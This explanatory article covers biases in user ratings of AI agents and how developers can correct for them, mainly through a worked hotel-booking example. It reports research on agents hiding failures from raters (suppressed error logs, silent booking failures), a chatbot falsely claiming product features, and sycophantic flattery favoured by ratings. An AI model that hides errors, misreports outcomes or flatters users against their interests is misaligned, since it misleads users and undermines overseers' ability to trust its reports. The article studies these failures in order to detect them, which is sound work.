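Inverse propensity weighting is a common correction when some groups respond more than others. *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016) applies it to ratings in recommender systems and notes that survey statisticians already used it widely. A propensity is the probability that someone will leave a rating, based on what the developer knows about them. Each rating gets a weight of 1 divided by its propensity, so a rating from a group that seldom responds represents more of the people who didn't rate.

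Take a small example of 1,000 sessions, and suppose for now that only the type of customer affects who responds:

| | Solo travellers | People booking for a group |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 500 | 500 |
| Ratings | 20 | 100 |
| Thumbs up | 18 | 50 |

The unweighted share is 68 ÷ 120, or 56.7%, and it mostly reflects the group bookers. The correction has four steps:

1. Estimate each group's propensity: 20 ÷ 500 = 4% for solo travellers and 100 ÷ 500 = 20% for group bookers.
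2. Invert it to get the weights: 25 and 5.
3. Multiply the thumbs up by the weights: 18 × 25 = 450 and 50 × 5 = 250.
4. Divide the total by the number of sessions: 700 ÷ 1,000 = 70%.

This is the share the agent would get if everyone rated, provided that the silent members of each group think like those who responded.

The estimate depends heavily on a few people's ratings. If one solo traveller had chosen thumbs down instead of thumbs up, the result would have dropped by 2.5 points, compared with half a point for a group booker. *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) lists this high variance and the need for accurate propensities as weaknesses of the method. Developers sometimes cap the largest weights, which reduces the variance but brings back some of the bias.

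### When silence depends on the outcome

Weighting fails if whatever makes people respond is missing from the developer's records. *StableDR* (2022) defines the propensity as the probability of a rating given observed features. The developer can observe whether a customer travels alone, but cannot tell from ratings alone whether the booking succeeded.

Suppose the booking agent's original 10,000 sessions split like this:

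| | Solo travellers | People booking for a group |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Successes (hidden from the developer) | 4,800 | 3,200 |
| Ratings | 142 | 278 |
| Thumbs up | 98 | 82 |

Group bookings fail more often, and within each group customers still rate 2.5% of successes and 11% of failures. The weights are 5,000 ÷ 142 = 35.2 and 5,000 ÷ 278 = 18.0. Weighting raises the thumbs-up share from 42.9% to 49.3%, still far below 65.8%. It corrects the balance between the two groups, but failures remain over-represented within each group because ratings of successes and failures get the same weight.

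Weighting ratings by outcome would work. Each rating of a success would count 40 times (1 ÷ 0.025) and each rating of a failure 9.1 times (1 ÷ 0.11), giving exactly 65.8%. But a developer who knows how often customers rate successes and failures must already know which sessions succeeded, and doesn't need ratings to estimate the success rate. Weighting by features closely tied to the outcome, such as a call to customer support the next morning, can correct part of the bias, but weighting by age or country probably can't.

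The same problem affects ordinary surveys. *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance under Survey Nonresponse with Panel Data* (2024), a study of poverty in Australia, notes that survey designers mostly use weights based on the assumption that nonresponse is random, which it calls implausible for voluntary surveys.

Without any assumption about the silent customers, the ratings leave a wide range of possible values for the share of all customers who would give a thumbs up. If all 9,580 silent customers would have given a thumbs down, the share would be 180 ÷ 10,000, or 1.8%. If all would have given a thumbs up, it would be 97.6%. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls a quantity "partially identified" when the observed data fit more than one value of it. The ratings don't determine the agent's success rate either. An agent that succeeded in only 42.9% of sessions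 would produce the same 180 thumbs up and 240 thumbs down if customers never made a rating error and responded 4.2% of the time whether or not the agent succeeded.

More ratings of this kind wouldn't help. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) distinguishes uncertainty from a small sample, which shrinks as data accumulate, from uncertainty due to missing answers, which shrinks only with better data. A million sessions with the same response rates would still leave a range from 1.8% to 97.6%.

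### Inviting a random sample

The developer can correct for this by choosing whom to ask. Suppose the booking agent invites a random 1,000 customers to rate their sessions. About 800 will have had a successful booking and 200 a failed one, because selection doesn't depend on the outcome. If they all answer, and answer as the volunteers with the same outcome did, about 658 will give a thumbs up, which matches the 65.8% from the formula.

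The figure assumes that the invitations are random, that everyone answers, and that volunteers make rating errors at the same rate as other people. The third assumption is the hardest to defend before the survey. A customer annoyed enough to volunteer a thumbs down on a correct booking may not be typical, and invited customers with successful bookings might give a thumbs up more often than the volunteers' 80%. Once the answers are in, the developer no longer needs this assumption because the survey measures the share directly.

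Not everyone will answer. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 customers do, and 395 of them (65.8%) give a thumbs up. The 400 who didn't answer could all have disapproved or all have approved, so the share for the full 1,000 lies between 395 ÷ 1,000 = 39.5% and 795 ÷ 1,000 = 79.5%. These worst-case bounds assume only that the invitations were random and that each silent customer would have given a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Sampling error widens the range by up to about three percentage points at either end.

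The bounds apply to the approval rate, not the success rate. In this example, the true success rate is 80%, just above the upper bound. Getting more customers to respond would not correct the rating errors. To do that, someone has to establish the true outcome of a random sample of sessions.

Bounds as wide as 40 points are often too wide to use. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference*, the statistician William Cochran tried worst-case bounds on surveys with missing answers in 1953 but dropped them because they were so conservative. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) dates the formal theory to work by the economist Charles Manski in 1989. If a developer surveys customers to compare two prompt versions and 60% of each group respond, the bounds on the difference are twice as wide, at 80 points, and will nearly always include zero.

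The width of the bounds equals the share of invited customers who don't answer, so if reminders raise the response rate from 60% to 90%, the bounds shrink from 40 points to 10. Inviting another 10,000 customers at the same 60% response rate leaves the width unchanged, so the money is usually better spent on trying again to reach the people who ignored the first invitation. The developer could also phone a random 100 of the 400 customers who didn't answer. If all 100 respond, they can stand in for the 400, and only sampling error remains.

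Knowing why answers are missing also helps. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016), on HIV in Malawi, distinguished test results missing for reasons unrelated to people's health, such as careless data collection, from those missing for other reasons. Suppose 100 of the 400 silent customers never received the invitation because a mail server was down. The developer can drop them, which changes the bounds to 395 ÷ 900 and 695 ÷ 900, or 43.9% to 77.2%. This works only if the outage was unrelated to how the bookings went. If it also lost confirmation emails, dropping those customers would hide failures.

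Developers can also state an assumption about how far the silent customers' approval rate could be from the respondents'. If the difference is at most 20 percentage points in either direction, the approval rate among all customers is between 57.8% and 73.8%. Someone who finds 20 points too generous or too strict can use another number.

### When users rate: four findings from Meta

Randomly inviting users to rate corrects for who rates, but ratings also depend on when users give them. A user may rate at the end of a conversation because of something the agent did much earlier, or because the exchange is ending pleasantly. In both cases, the system attaches the rating to the latest message. This does little harm to a count of satisfied sessions, but it can seriously distort the training of a model that learns from individual messages.

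*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta encountered this problem with its process of the same name, which it used to improve the language models behind AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Starting from Meta's Llama 3.1 model, the team built 15 versions using conversations, comparisons by trained annotators, and user behaviour. The goal was engagement, meaning how many people chatted and how much, so there was no equivalent of a correct booking.

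The team trained a model that takes the character's instructions, the conversation so far and a candidate response, and estimates the probability that the user would give that response a thumbs up. In a small study, it largely agreed with the preference model, a reward model trained on annotators' comparisons. But Nie and colleagues found four biases in user-signal models of this kind. They report these as observations and do not measure how much damage each one does.

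**Late ratings.** Users often gave a thumbs up to a concrete answer but not to the early clarifying question that led to it. The model learned to favor long answers over clarifying questions. A booking agent trained on such ratings would learn that "Do you mean Friday the 14th or Saturday the 15th?" earns no thumbs up. It might then guess the date, even though the question made a correct booking possible.

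**Friendly endings.** Users tended to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and phrases like "have a good night" are common. A model trained on these ratings then scores pleasantries higher. Han and colleagues found the same pattern in heart reactions to Meta AI, where messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. When the team trained a chatbot partly to increase predicted hearts, the share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the most strongly trained version. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original, which ratings given late in a conversation would also encourage.

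**Ratios that differ by task.** The balance of positive and negative ratings varied a lot between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. A model can therefore predict thumbs fairly well by recognising the task and ignoring the quality of the response. Suppose customers of the booking agent give a thumbs up to 80% of the new reservations they rate and 20% of the cancellations. A model that had learned only these rates would score a botched reservation above a perfect cancellation. A developer who kept the highest-scoring sessions as training examples would keep hardly any cancellations. Balancing the positive and negative examples within each task before training removes this shortcut.

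The models gave too much weight to the user's mood earlier in the conversation. If a customer has just written "perfect, thank you", the next message gets a high score even if it contains the wrong price. After an angry exchange, a correct fix may get a low score.

Because of these biases, and after the twelfth version failed, the team decided not to use the thumbs-up model as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. If saying goodbye raised the score, the chatbot would learn to say goodbye more often.

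Instead, they used the model to help rank candidate responses in rejection sampling. For each user message, an existing model writes several responses. Scoring models rank them, and the best one becomes a training example if its score is above a threshold. The preference model remained the main source of scores, and the thumbs-up prediction was an additional one.

Ranking limits the damage because the score is only used to choose among responses that existing models already produce. It also seems to reduce the biases from the task and the user's earlier mood. All the candidates answer the same message in the same conversation, so much of this distortion cancels out. The biases from late ratings and friendly endings don't cancel, because one candidate may ask a necessary question while another gives a confident guess and a friendly closing. Since the team rebuilt the set of examples for each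 new version, a small preference for confident, friendly responses could still add up over time.

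## Why users approve of failures and reject good work

Even without selection bias, rating errors would keep the booking agent's thumbs-up share 14.2 points below its success rate. Research on these errors suggests three main causes: people like being told they are right, they dislike extra effort, and they can't see everything the agent did. Each cause can lead users to approve of failures or reject good work. For example, someone who likes being told they are right may approve of a wrong answer that confirms their belief and reject a correct one that contradicts it.

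### Agreement

Researchers call a model sycophantic if it agrees with or flatters users in ways that make its answers less accurate or harm the users' interests. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported two experiments on how such models affect people. The version published in *Science* under the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added a third, bringing the total to 2,405 participants, all in the United States.

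Two of the experiments used written scenarios. Participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In each dispute, the forum had blamed the poster, but OpenAI's GPT-4o had taken the poster's side. Each participant read either GPT-4o's approving reply or a rewritten version that agreed with the forum. One experiment also varied the reply's tone, from machine-like to warm, and the other varied whether participants believed a human or an AI had written it. In the live-chat experiment, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified.

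The table shows how much approving replies changed people's answers on seven-point scales, compared with disapproving ones:

| | Scenarios, tone varied (804 people) | Scenarios, source varied (801) | Live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking the same source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
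| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

People rated the approving replies higher for quality, even in the scenarios, where these replies contradicted the forum's verdict. A warm tone did not significantly change these ratings, which suggests that people were rewarding the agreement itself. Their comments would not have alerted a developer either. Cheng and colleagues report that participants mentioned objectivity about as often when describing the approving chatbot as when describing the disapproving one.

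The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral reply, so they don't show how much a flattering answer would gain over a balanced one. In the live chats, nobody had established who was in the right, so some people who gave the disapproving chatbot a low rating may have had good reason to.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues had earlier found a preference for agreement in data that Anthropic used for training. They used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of replies on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. They then estimated how much each feature changed the probability that people would prefer a reply. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, but no single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points,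 and people also favoured truthful replies.

The team also collected 266 misconceptions and had crowdworkers choose between a persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception and one that explained why it was wrong. The crowdworkers usually chose the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognise. They didn't hold the misconceptions and couldn't look anything up, so their mistakes show that a persuasive falsehood can fool a neutral rater. A user who already believes the falsehood has a further reason to prefer the reply that endorses it.

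The wording of a correction matters too. A reward model trained partly on people's judgments scored the persuasive falsehood higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the correction higher when an explanation was included, although for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the falsehood higher 45% of the time. A booking agent telling a customer that a rate is non-refundable should therefore quote the hotel's terms.

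More recent work suggests that the preference for agreement is modest and often reasonable. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had an AI judge score how strongly replies agreed with the user in three collections of human comparisons. In Anthropic's data, the share of comparisons in which people preferred the reply that agreed more was 10.6 percentage points higher than the share in which they preferred the one that agreed less. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare models, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, a collection from five countries designed to study differences in values. Usually the two replies agreed with the user equally. Many of the users' claims were also true, and in those cases people were right to prefer agreement.

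Whether raters prefer agreeable replies depends on who the raters are. When users made moral or interpersonal claims that the judge considered invalid, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3 points. Chatbot Arena voters are more like a product's users because they judge answers to their own questions, so the annotators' result doesn't show that thumbs ratings are free of a bias towards agreeable replies.

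Users are often right, so agreement earning more thumbs up doesn't prove that they are rewarding it at the expense of accuracy. To test for this, a developer can take rated sessions in which the customer said something checkable, such as "this rate is refundable", look up the hotel's terms, and exclude the sessions where the claim was true. If the agent earns more thumbs up for endorsing the remaining false claims than for correcting them, customers are putting agreement ahead of accuracy.

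### Effort

An agent that makes users think can improve the result but lower its own rating. Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) showed this in a Microsoft Research experiment, reported in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*. They had 297 workers each write two professional briefs with OpenAI's GPT-5.3, one about a four-day week for city employees and one about introducing hybrid work at a client company.

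For the first brief, 153 participants used what the researchers call a scaffold, a set of on-screen controls that made them plan before the AI wrote anything. They entered the brief's message, intended reader and purpose, then chose from options for its structure and the points to cover. The other 144 participants had an ordinary chat window next to a document. Everyone wrote the second brief without the scaffold.

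An AI judge scored the essays from 1 to 4 on seven criteria, including the quality of the argument and the feasibility of the recommendation. The scaffold raised the average score for the first brief by 0.089 points. Human raters, who scored a sample of the essays on the same criteria, found a gain of 0.440. The humans saw headings and layout, which the researchers had removed before giving the text to the judge, so better presentation may explain part of the difference. The judge's scores also agreed only moderately with the human ones.

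The participants who used the scaffold nevertheless rated the AI 0.342 points less helpful on a five-point scale and felt less in control. They spent 28 minutes on the brief, compared with 16 in the other group, and reported a higher mental load (4.71 versus 3.96 on a ten-point scale).

Some benefits came only after people had given this rating. Participants who had used the scaffold also wrote slightly better second briefs, by 0.070 points on the judge's scale, and their mental load was no longer noticeably higher by then. Three days later, 64.6% of them could recall the topic of their first brief, compared with 45.6% of the other group, though only 159 people answered that survey.

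The lower rating may be reasonable, since someone can find the AI less helpful if they think a slightly better brief isn't worth another 11 minutes. The participants also couldn't compare their brief with the one they would have written without the scaffold. A developer makes a mistake by treating the helpfulness rating as a measure of quality and removing a feature that improved the brief. Kewenig and colleagues point to a similar result from teaching, where students learn more in classes that demand active work but feel they have learned less.

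People also avoid effort even when they have a reason to make an effort. The researchers offered £20 for each brief that ranked in the top five, yet for the second brief 119 of the 297 participants copied much of the task description into the chat instead of saying what they wanted.

Users of agents spend much of their effort answering questions. A question about an ambiguous date can prevent a wrong booking, but many questions waste the user's time. In the simulated errands that Li and colleagues studied, agents asked 609 clarifying questions, and only 24% concerned a requirement the user had left out. A thumbs down from a user who has just answered three pointless questions is fair criticism.

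A developer can tell useful effort from wasted effort by grouping sessions by how many questions the agent asked, then comparing the success rate and the thumbs-up share. Difficult requests lead to more questions, so the developer should randomly vary how readily the agent asks to make the groups comparable. If more questions produce more correct bookings but fewer thumbs up, customers are penalising useful work. If the success rate doesn't change, the customers' complaint is justified and the developer should remove the questions. Thumbs down with the reason "too slow" on correct bookings are an early hint that this comparison is worth making.

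### Outcomes the rater can't see

Even patient users who aren't swayed by flattery will misjudge an agent if they can't see what happened. Bodhwani and colleagues had an AI judge estimate how satisfied customers were with 25 customer-service agents. The judge saw the conversations but not the tool calls or the task. Every agent scored higher on satisfaction than on actual success. Two other AI judges, which could see whether the agent had resolved the task, produced scores much closer to the success rate. The judges were asked different questions, so what they could see may not explain the whole difference.

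Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out mathematically what happens when a developer trains an agent on judgments from people who see only part of its work. They give the example of ChatGPT, whose users click thumbs up or thumbs down without seeing the online content the model used.

Suppose that each session has a true value, G, which depends on everything that happened. The rater sees part of it, forms a belief about the rest, and judges the session by the value they expect it to have, G_obs. If G_obs is higher than G, the difference is the overestimation error. If G_obs is lower, the difference is the underestimation error. For every session, then:

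G_obs = G + overestimation − underestimation

The same equation holds for averages over many sessions. Training on the ratings raises the average G_obs, whether or not the average G also rises. Lang and colleagues define two ways this can go wrong, both by comparison with the agent with the highest average G.

An agent shows deceptive inflation when raters overestimate it more than they would the best agent, and it looks better to them than the best agent as a result. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive. An agent shows overjustification when raters underestimate it less than they would the best agent, but its true value is lower than the best agent's. Such an agent gives up some real value to make its good work visible.

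The paper proves that if training produces the agent that looks best to raters, and this differs from the agent that is best, at least one of the two failures must occur. The proof assumes that what happened in a session fully determines what the rater sees. The agent that looks best has a higher average G_obs than the best agent but a lower average G, so its average G_obs minus G is larger. By the equation, this requires more overestimation or less underestimation.

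In the paper's example of deceptive inflation, an agent has to install two pieces of software, and the rater sees only a log. The second installation may fail, but the agent can add a short command that keeps error messages out of the log. A rater who finds no message about the second installation can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried. If the rater thinks hiding is unlikely, they will rate a clean log above one that shows an error, and training will favour the agent that hides its errors.

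Too much suspicion leads to overjustification, in which the agent reports its work in more detail than the rater wants. In another example, a successful installation leaves no message in the log. A rater who assumes that silence means the agent skipped the step will undervalue good work and may wrongly reject it. The agent can avoid this by printing a long, detailed log, which the rater would rather not read but still prefers to silence. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next. Telling users to be more skeptical therefore doesn't solve the problem, because it can replace hidden errors with padded reports.

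Lang and colleagues also tried to correct for what the rater can't see by giving the training method an exact description of the rater's beliefs. In four small simulations, ordinary training never produced the best behaviour. The corrected method did in three, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the agent still hid errors. A successful installation looked the same to the rater whether or not the agent had suppressed error messages, so the ratings contained no information about which the rater would have preferred. Outside a simulation, developers also wouldn't have an exact description of each user's beliefs.

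### A booking agent that hides its errors

Suppose the booking agent's developer releases a second version that leaves out error messages. When the hotel's system rejected a reservation, the original version told the customer, who could often choose another room. The second version sends the usual confirmation. Customers can no longer rescue those bookings, and the number of successes falls from 8,000 to 7,600 in 10,000 sessions:

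| Second version | Sessions | Thumbs up | Thumbs down | No rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task succeeded | 7,600 | 152 | 38 | 7,410 |
| Task failed | 2,400 | 144 | 48 | 2,208 |
| Total | 10,000 | 296 | 86 | 9,618 |

Customers with successful bookings rate them as before. Customers with failed bookings gave the original version 20 thumbs up and 200 thumbs down, but they give the second version 144 thumbs up and 48 thumbs down, because most of them don't yet know that anything went wrong.

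The second version's thumbs-up share is 77.5% (296 of 382), compared with 42.9% for the original. A developer who chose between them by this number would pick the version that fails 400 more customers. Nearly half of the second version's thumbs up (144 of 296) are false approvals, compared with one in nine for the original.

Surveying a random sample of customers would remove the selection bias but still rank the two versions in the wrong order. If everyone answered as the volunteers with the same outcome did, the second version's approval rate would be 0.76 × 0.80 + 0.24 × 0.75, or 78.8%, compared with 65.8% for the original.

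The traces can reveal when the agent hides a failure, because they contain the hotel system's error messages. The developer can count the sessions in which a reservation failed and the agent's closing message didn't mention it. Another warning sign is that thumbs down fall, here from 240 to 86, while calls to the hotel and complaints at reception increase. With overjustification, the agent's messages get longer and contain more proof of work, and ratings improve, but the success rate stays the same or falls.

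### Asking after the consequences are known

If users misjudge an agent's work because they don't yet know the outcome, a developer can wait to ask for ratings until they do. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation) with chatbots that advise people on what to buy, where to eat and which courses to take.

In the shopping task, the chatbot could see the details of three products, but the customer had to ask about them. The customer needed a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, and could buy one product or nothing. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. If the cheapest suitable television cost $400 and the customer paid $500 for another suitable one, the score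 was 0.8.

Researchers used a larger language model to play the customers and choose between two chatbot services. For immediate feedback, the model chose right after deciding what to buy. For hindsight feedback, it was first shown how the purchase had turned out. The researchers then trained chatbots on these preferences. With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while the purchase score fell below zero. One chatbot claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when none did. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction and the purchase score both rose.

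Waiting for real outcomes is slow, and letting people suffer bad ones can be unethical, so Liang and colleagues simulated the outcomes. They argue that the simulation doesn't have to be accurate, as long as it doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the customer. An exaggerated promise can raise the customer's hopes, but the chatbot gains nothing from it because the simulated product stays the same.

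The team also had 200 people shop with a chatbot trained in one of these two ways. Participants rated the chatbot after making their decision. Buyers then learned whether their purchase met the requirement and chose whether to keep or return it. Finally, all participants rated the chatbot again.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
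| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Customers gave the two chatbots almost identical first ratings, although one chatbot left its customers much worse off. First ratings correlated with purchase scores for the chatbot trained on hindsight feedback, but the researchers found no significant correlation for the other. Immediate ratings may therefore be informative only while an agent reports honestly. A developer who has confirmed that ratings track success needs to check again after changing the agent.

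The purchases were imaginary, the chatbots' answers came from a prepared set, and buyers learned one clear fact about the product. Many real outcomes are less clear or take longer to appear. A hotel booking is easier to judge, because the customer finds out at reception whether it exists. The developer could ask on the day of arrival, "Did the hotel have the booking you asked for?" If all customers answered correctly, 80% would say yes for the original version and 76% for the one that hides errors, so the better version would score higher.

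Keeping both answers also helps identify the cause of an error. If a customer gives a thumbs up after the confirmation but answers "no" at the hotel, they first approved a failure they couldn't yet see. A sudden increase in such pairs after an update suggests that the new version makes failures harder for users to see. Showing the hotel's own reservation record next to the rating buttons gives the developer some of the same benefit without the wait.

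Hindsight is less useful against errors caused by agreement or effort, because users may never see the alternative. Someone who follows flattering advice and doesn't apologise won't learn how the other person would have responded, and someone who skips the planning won't see the better brief. To find these errors, a developer has to randomly assign users to different versions and measure the results separately from the ratings, as Kewenig and colleagues did with essays.

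## Checking a single rating or comment against evidence

Asking customers on the day of arrival can reveal that they approved of a failed booking, but the answer may come weeks later. A reviewer can often check a rating the same day, because the trace contains the customer's request and the hotel's system contains the reservation. The reviewer can be a person or an AI judge, and should answer five questions in order:

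1. Is the reaction a clear verdict on the result? If not, record "no verdict" and stop, because the reaction is not evidence of success or failure.
2. Which words or actions support that reading? Copy them into the record. If there are none, change the reading to "no verdict".
3. Was the verdict fair, given what the customer asked for? Record the answer in a separate field and leave the verdict as it is.
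4. Does an outcome check agree? Look up the reservation. If it matches the verdict, accept the rating as evidence.
5. If the sources conflict, who decides? Pass the case to whoever is best placed to know the disputed fact.

The reviewer should decide what the customer meant before looking up the reservation. Someone who already knows that a booking failed can easily read irritation into a neutral "okay".

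### What the user expressed, and whether it was fair

*The Verification Horizon* describes an AI judge that labelled the Qwen Team's coding conversations using much the same questions about verdict, wording and fairness. The judge annotated 535,737 rounds from 125,528 sessions, where a round is one user message and the assistant's complete response to it. A field called polarity recorded whether each message expressed a positive, negative or neutral view of the assistant's previous response. A separate field recorded whether the judge rated the user's evaluation as fair.

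Because the two fields are separate, the judge can mark a user's evaluation as unfair without changing the polarity the user expressed. In one of the team's examples, a user complains that the assistant can't even read a file, but another program on the user's machine has locked it. In another, the assistant has written a function that never stops calling itself, and the user glances at its first line and says it looks fine. Both evaluations are unfair, but the polarity is negative in the first example and positive in the second. The judge's instructions are to check its own reasoning for words like "objectively", which suggest that its opinion has affected the polarity field.

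Every label had to cite words from the user's message. The lean towards neutral in doubtful cases followed the principle "better to miss than to mislabel". The instructions include some cases that a quick reader would get wrong:

| User's message | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Okay, next let's test Scenario B" | Neutral | "Okay" only introduces a new task |
| "Did you forget to add the index?" | Negative | The user already knows the answer |
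| An error message from running the assistant's code | Negative | The code didn't work |
| An error message the assistant had asked for | Neutral | The user is supplying information |

The judge labeled 76.6% of the messages neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Its confidence was high for 81.8% of the negative labels but only 18.7% of the neutral ones. A neutral label therefore often reflects uncertainty, and developers shouldn't count it as mild approval. Of the complaints, 56.6% were about faulty execution, 21.1% about a misunderstanding of the request, and only 6.3% about the assistant doing more than the user had asked.

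The team's instructions also say how to use each combination of labels in training data:

| Polarity | Fair? | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Yes | A good positive example |
| Positive | No | Never a positive example |
| Negative | Yes | A good negative example |
| Negative | No | Give it less weight or discard it |

In an appendix, the team reports that the judge rated 98.9% of user evaluations as reasonable and about 0.8% of negative annotations (roughly 650 of 82,000) as unfairly blaming the assistant. Negative messages made up 60.8% of rounds in sessions the judge rated as failures and 7.6% in those it rated as successes. The team concludes from these figures that the feedback is reliable.

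The figures are weaker evidence than they look. One judge assigned the polarity, the fairness and the outcome of the session from the same conversation, so its labels would tend to agree even if some were wrong. The team had also removed the assistant's reasoning and long tool outputs before the judge read the conversations, and did not check the judge's fairness labels against an independent test of the code. If a user approved code with a bug that the conversation didn't reveal, the judge could not have noticed. The 98.9% measures how often users' evaluations seemed plausible to the judge, not how often they were right, and these users were senior engineers.

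### Two bookings

In the booking agent's session BK-05230, a customer asked for two nights from 15 June. The agent's confirmation read "Your room is booked from 15 June", and the customer clicked thumbs up and wrote "Perfect, thank you so much!" In BK-04417, the session with the complaint about the wrong date, the trace shows that the customer typed "14 June" and approved that date again before the agent paid.

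| Question | BK-05230: thumbs up | BK-04417: thumbs down |
|---|---|---|
| Clear verdict on the result? | Yes, positive | Yes, negative |
| Supporting words | "Perfect" | "I asked for the 15th and got the 14th" |
| Fair, given the request? | It seems so: the confirmation has the right arrival date and no departure date | No: the customer asked for the 14th twice |
| Outcome check | One night reserved instead of two: failure | The 14th reserved, as requested: success |
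| Decision | False approval | False rejection |

The customer in BK-05230 was sincere, gave a clear verdict and had good reason to be satisfied. The failure appears only in the hotel's record. A reviewer who stopped after the fairness question would have stored this session as a positive example. The developer should remove it from the positive examples, have someone contact the customer about the missing night, and consider adding the departure date to every confirmation.

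The thumbs down in BK-04417 shouldn't count as a failed booking, but the complaint is still useful. The customer needs a room on the 15th, and someone may be able to change the reservation. If many customers make the same mistake, the developer should look at how the agent asks for dates.

If the customer in BK-05230 had written only "Thanks for your help", the reviewer should have stopped at the first question, because people thank an agent for its effort as well as its results.

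### What happens when a model learns from thanks

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) tested what happens when a model learns from users' reactions alone and nobody looks up the outcome. The study simulated 127 "lives" of a small language-model agent, most lasting two weeks and the longest a year. Every day the agent attempted 30 tasks, and a simulated user reacted to each attempt. Every night the system trained the agent on "lessons", the attempts that a judge had accepted. Regular exams measured how well the agent did on tasks it never practised. The agents used Qwen3 models with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone.

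Most of the lives took place in WebShop, a simulated online store, where exam scores from 0 to 100 measured how well purchases matched requests. Kongsilp first compared different ways of choosing the lessons, before building a model to read users' reactions:

| How the system chose lessons | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|
| By the true outcome | 63.2 |
| By the user's intended verdict, with no reading errors | 41.6 |
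| By the agent's own judgment of its work | 27.0 |
| By the agent's own judgment after reading the user's reaction | 23.1 |
| No training | 14.2 |

When agents judged themselves, they improved for about a week and then got worse. Five lives went on for a year, with the agent also reading the user's reactions, and these averaged 5 at the end.

Kongsilp then added a separate model to interpret the reactions. It was given the request, the user's next move and the user's words, but never the agent's work or its result. It labeled each attempt exactly right, acceptable, partly wrong or wrong, or marked the reaction as unclear. An attempt became a lesson only if the model was confident that the user approved. Kongsilp excluded this model from the nightly training, so the agent couldn't influence how its attempts were judged.

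There were three versions. The table shows five WebShop lives for each:

| Version | How it worked | Simulated users | Scores on day 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learned from one dataset's satisfaction labels | Reacted plainly to the outcome | Average 39.7 |
| 2 | Learned from a larger model's labels, including difficult cases | Could be polite, vague or silent | Two lives at 55 and 57, three collapsed |
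| 3 | First asked whether the reaction was a clear verdict | Same as for version 2 | Four lives at 53 to 60, one collapsed |

Agents that learned from the true outcome averaged 62 or 63 in all three experiments.

The three collapsed lives under version 2 fell to scores of 0 to 3 after a single night. In each, the agent had learned from between one and three conversations in which the shopper politely gave up. In one conversation, a shopper asked for loafers, the agent bought nothing, and the shopper wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me" and left. Version 2 gave this reaction its top score, with a confidence of 0.92. The agent had so few lessons on the first night that one failure could make up most of its training. Kongsilp ran five more lives with version 2 in which the agent trained only after collecting five new lessons, but two still ended at 3 or below.

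Version 3 was much less likely to mistake politeness for approval. Kongsilp tested both versions on the same 2,622 recorded reactions. Version 2 misclassified 15.8% of the give-ups and polite complaints as success, and version 3 only 1.0%. But version 3 recognised fewer of the plain acceptances, 59% compared with 70%. It is the better choice when a false approval does more harm than a missed one.

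However, the scores of the four surviving lives under version 3 fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60, although only 2% to 10% of their lessons were failures. These lives received about two lessons a day, while agents that learned from the true outcome received about 20. Kongsilp doesn't know whether having so few lessons caused the decline, because some lives in an earlier experiment had kept their gains for two weeks with even fewer.

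Using a larger model to read the reactions might not solve the politeness problem. The model that labelled the training data for versions 2 and 3 had 32 billion parameters and also wrote some of the difficult reactions. Under version 3's guide, it still labelled as approval about half of the politely unhappy and sarcastic messages it had written itself.

Even interpreting every comment perfectly wouldn't have helped in the last experiment, which used customer-service tasks from τ²-bench. The simulated customers see the conversation but not the company's database. Version 3 classified their thanks correctly, yet 80% of the conversations it accepted as lessons had failed. In one, a customer asked to cancel all upcoming flights, and the agent didn't complete the task. The customer still replied "C'est parfait. Merci pour votre aide", and version 3 gave this the top score with a confidence of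 0.99.

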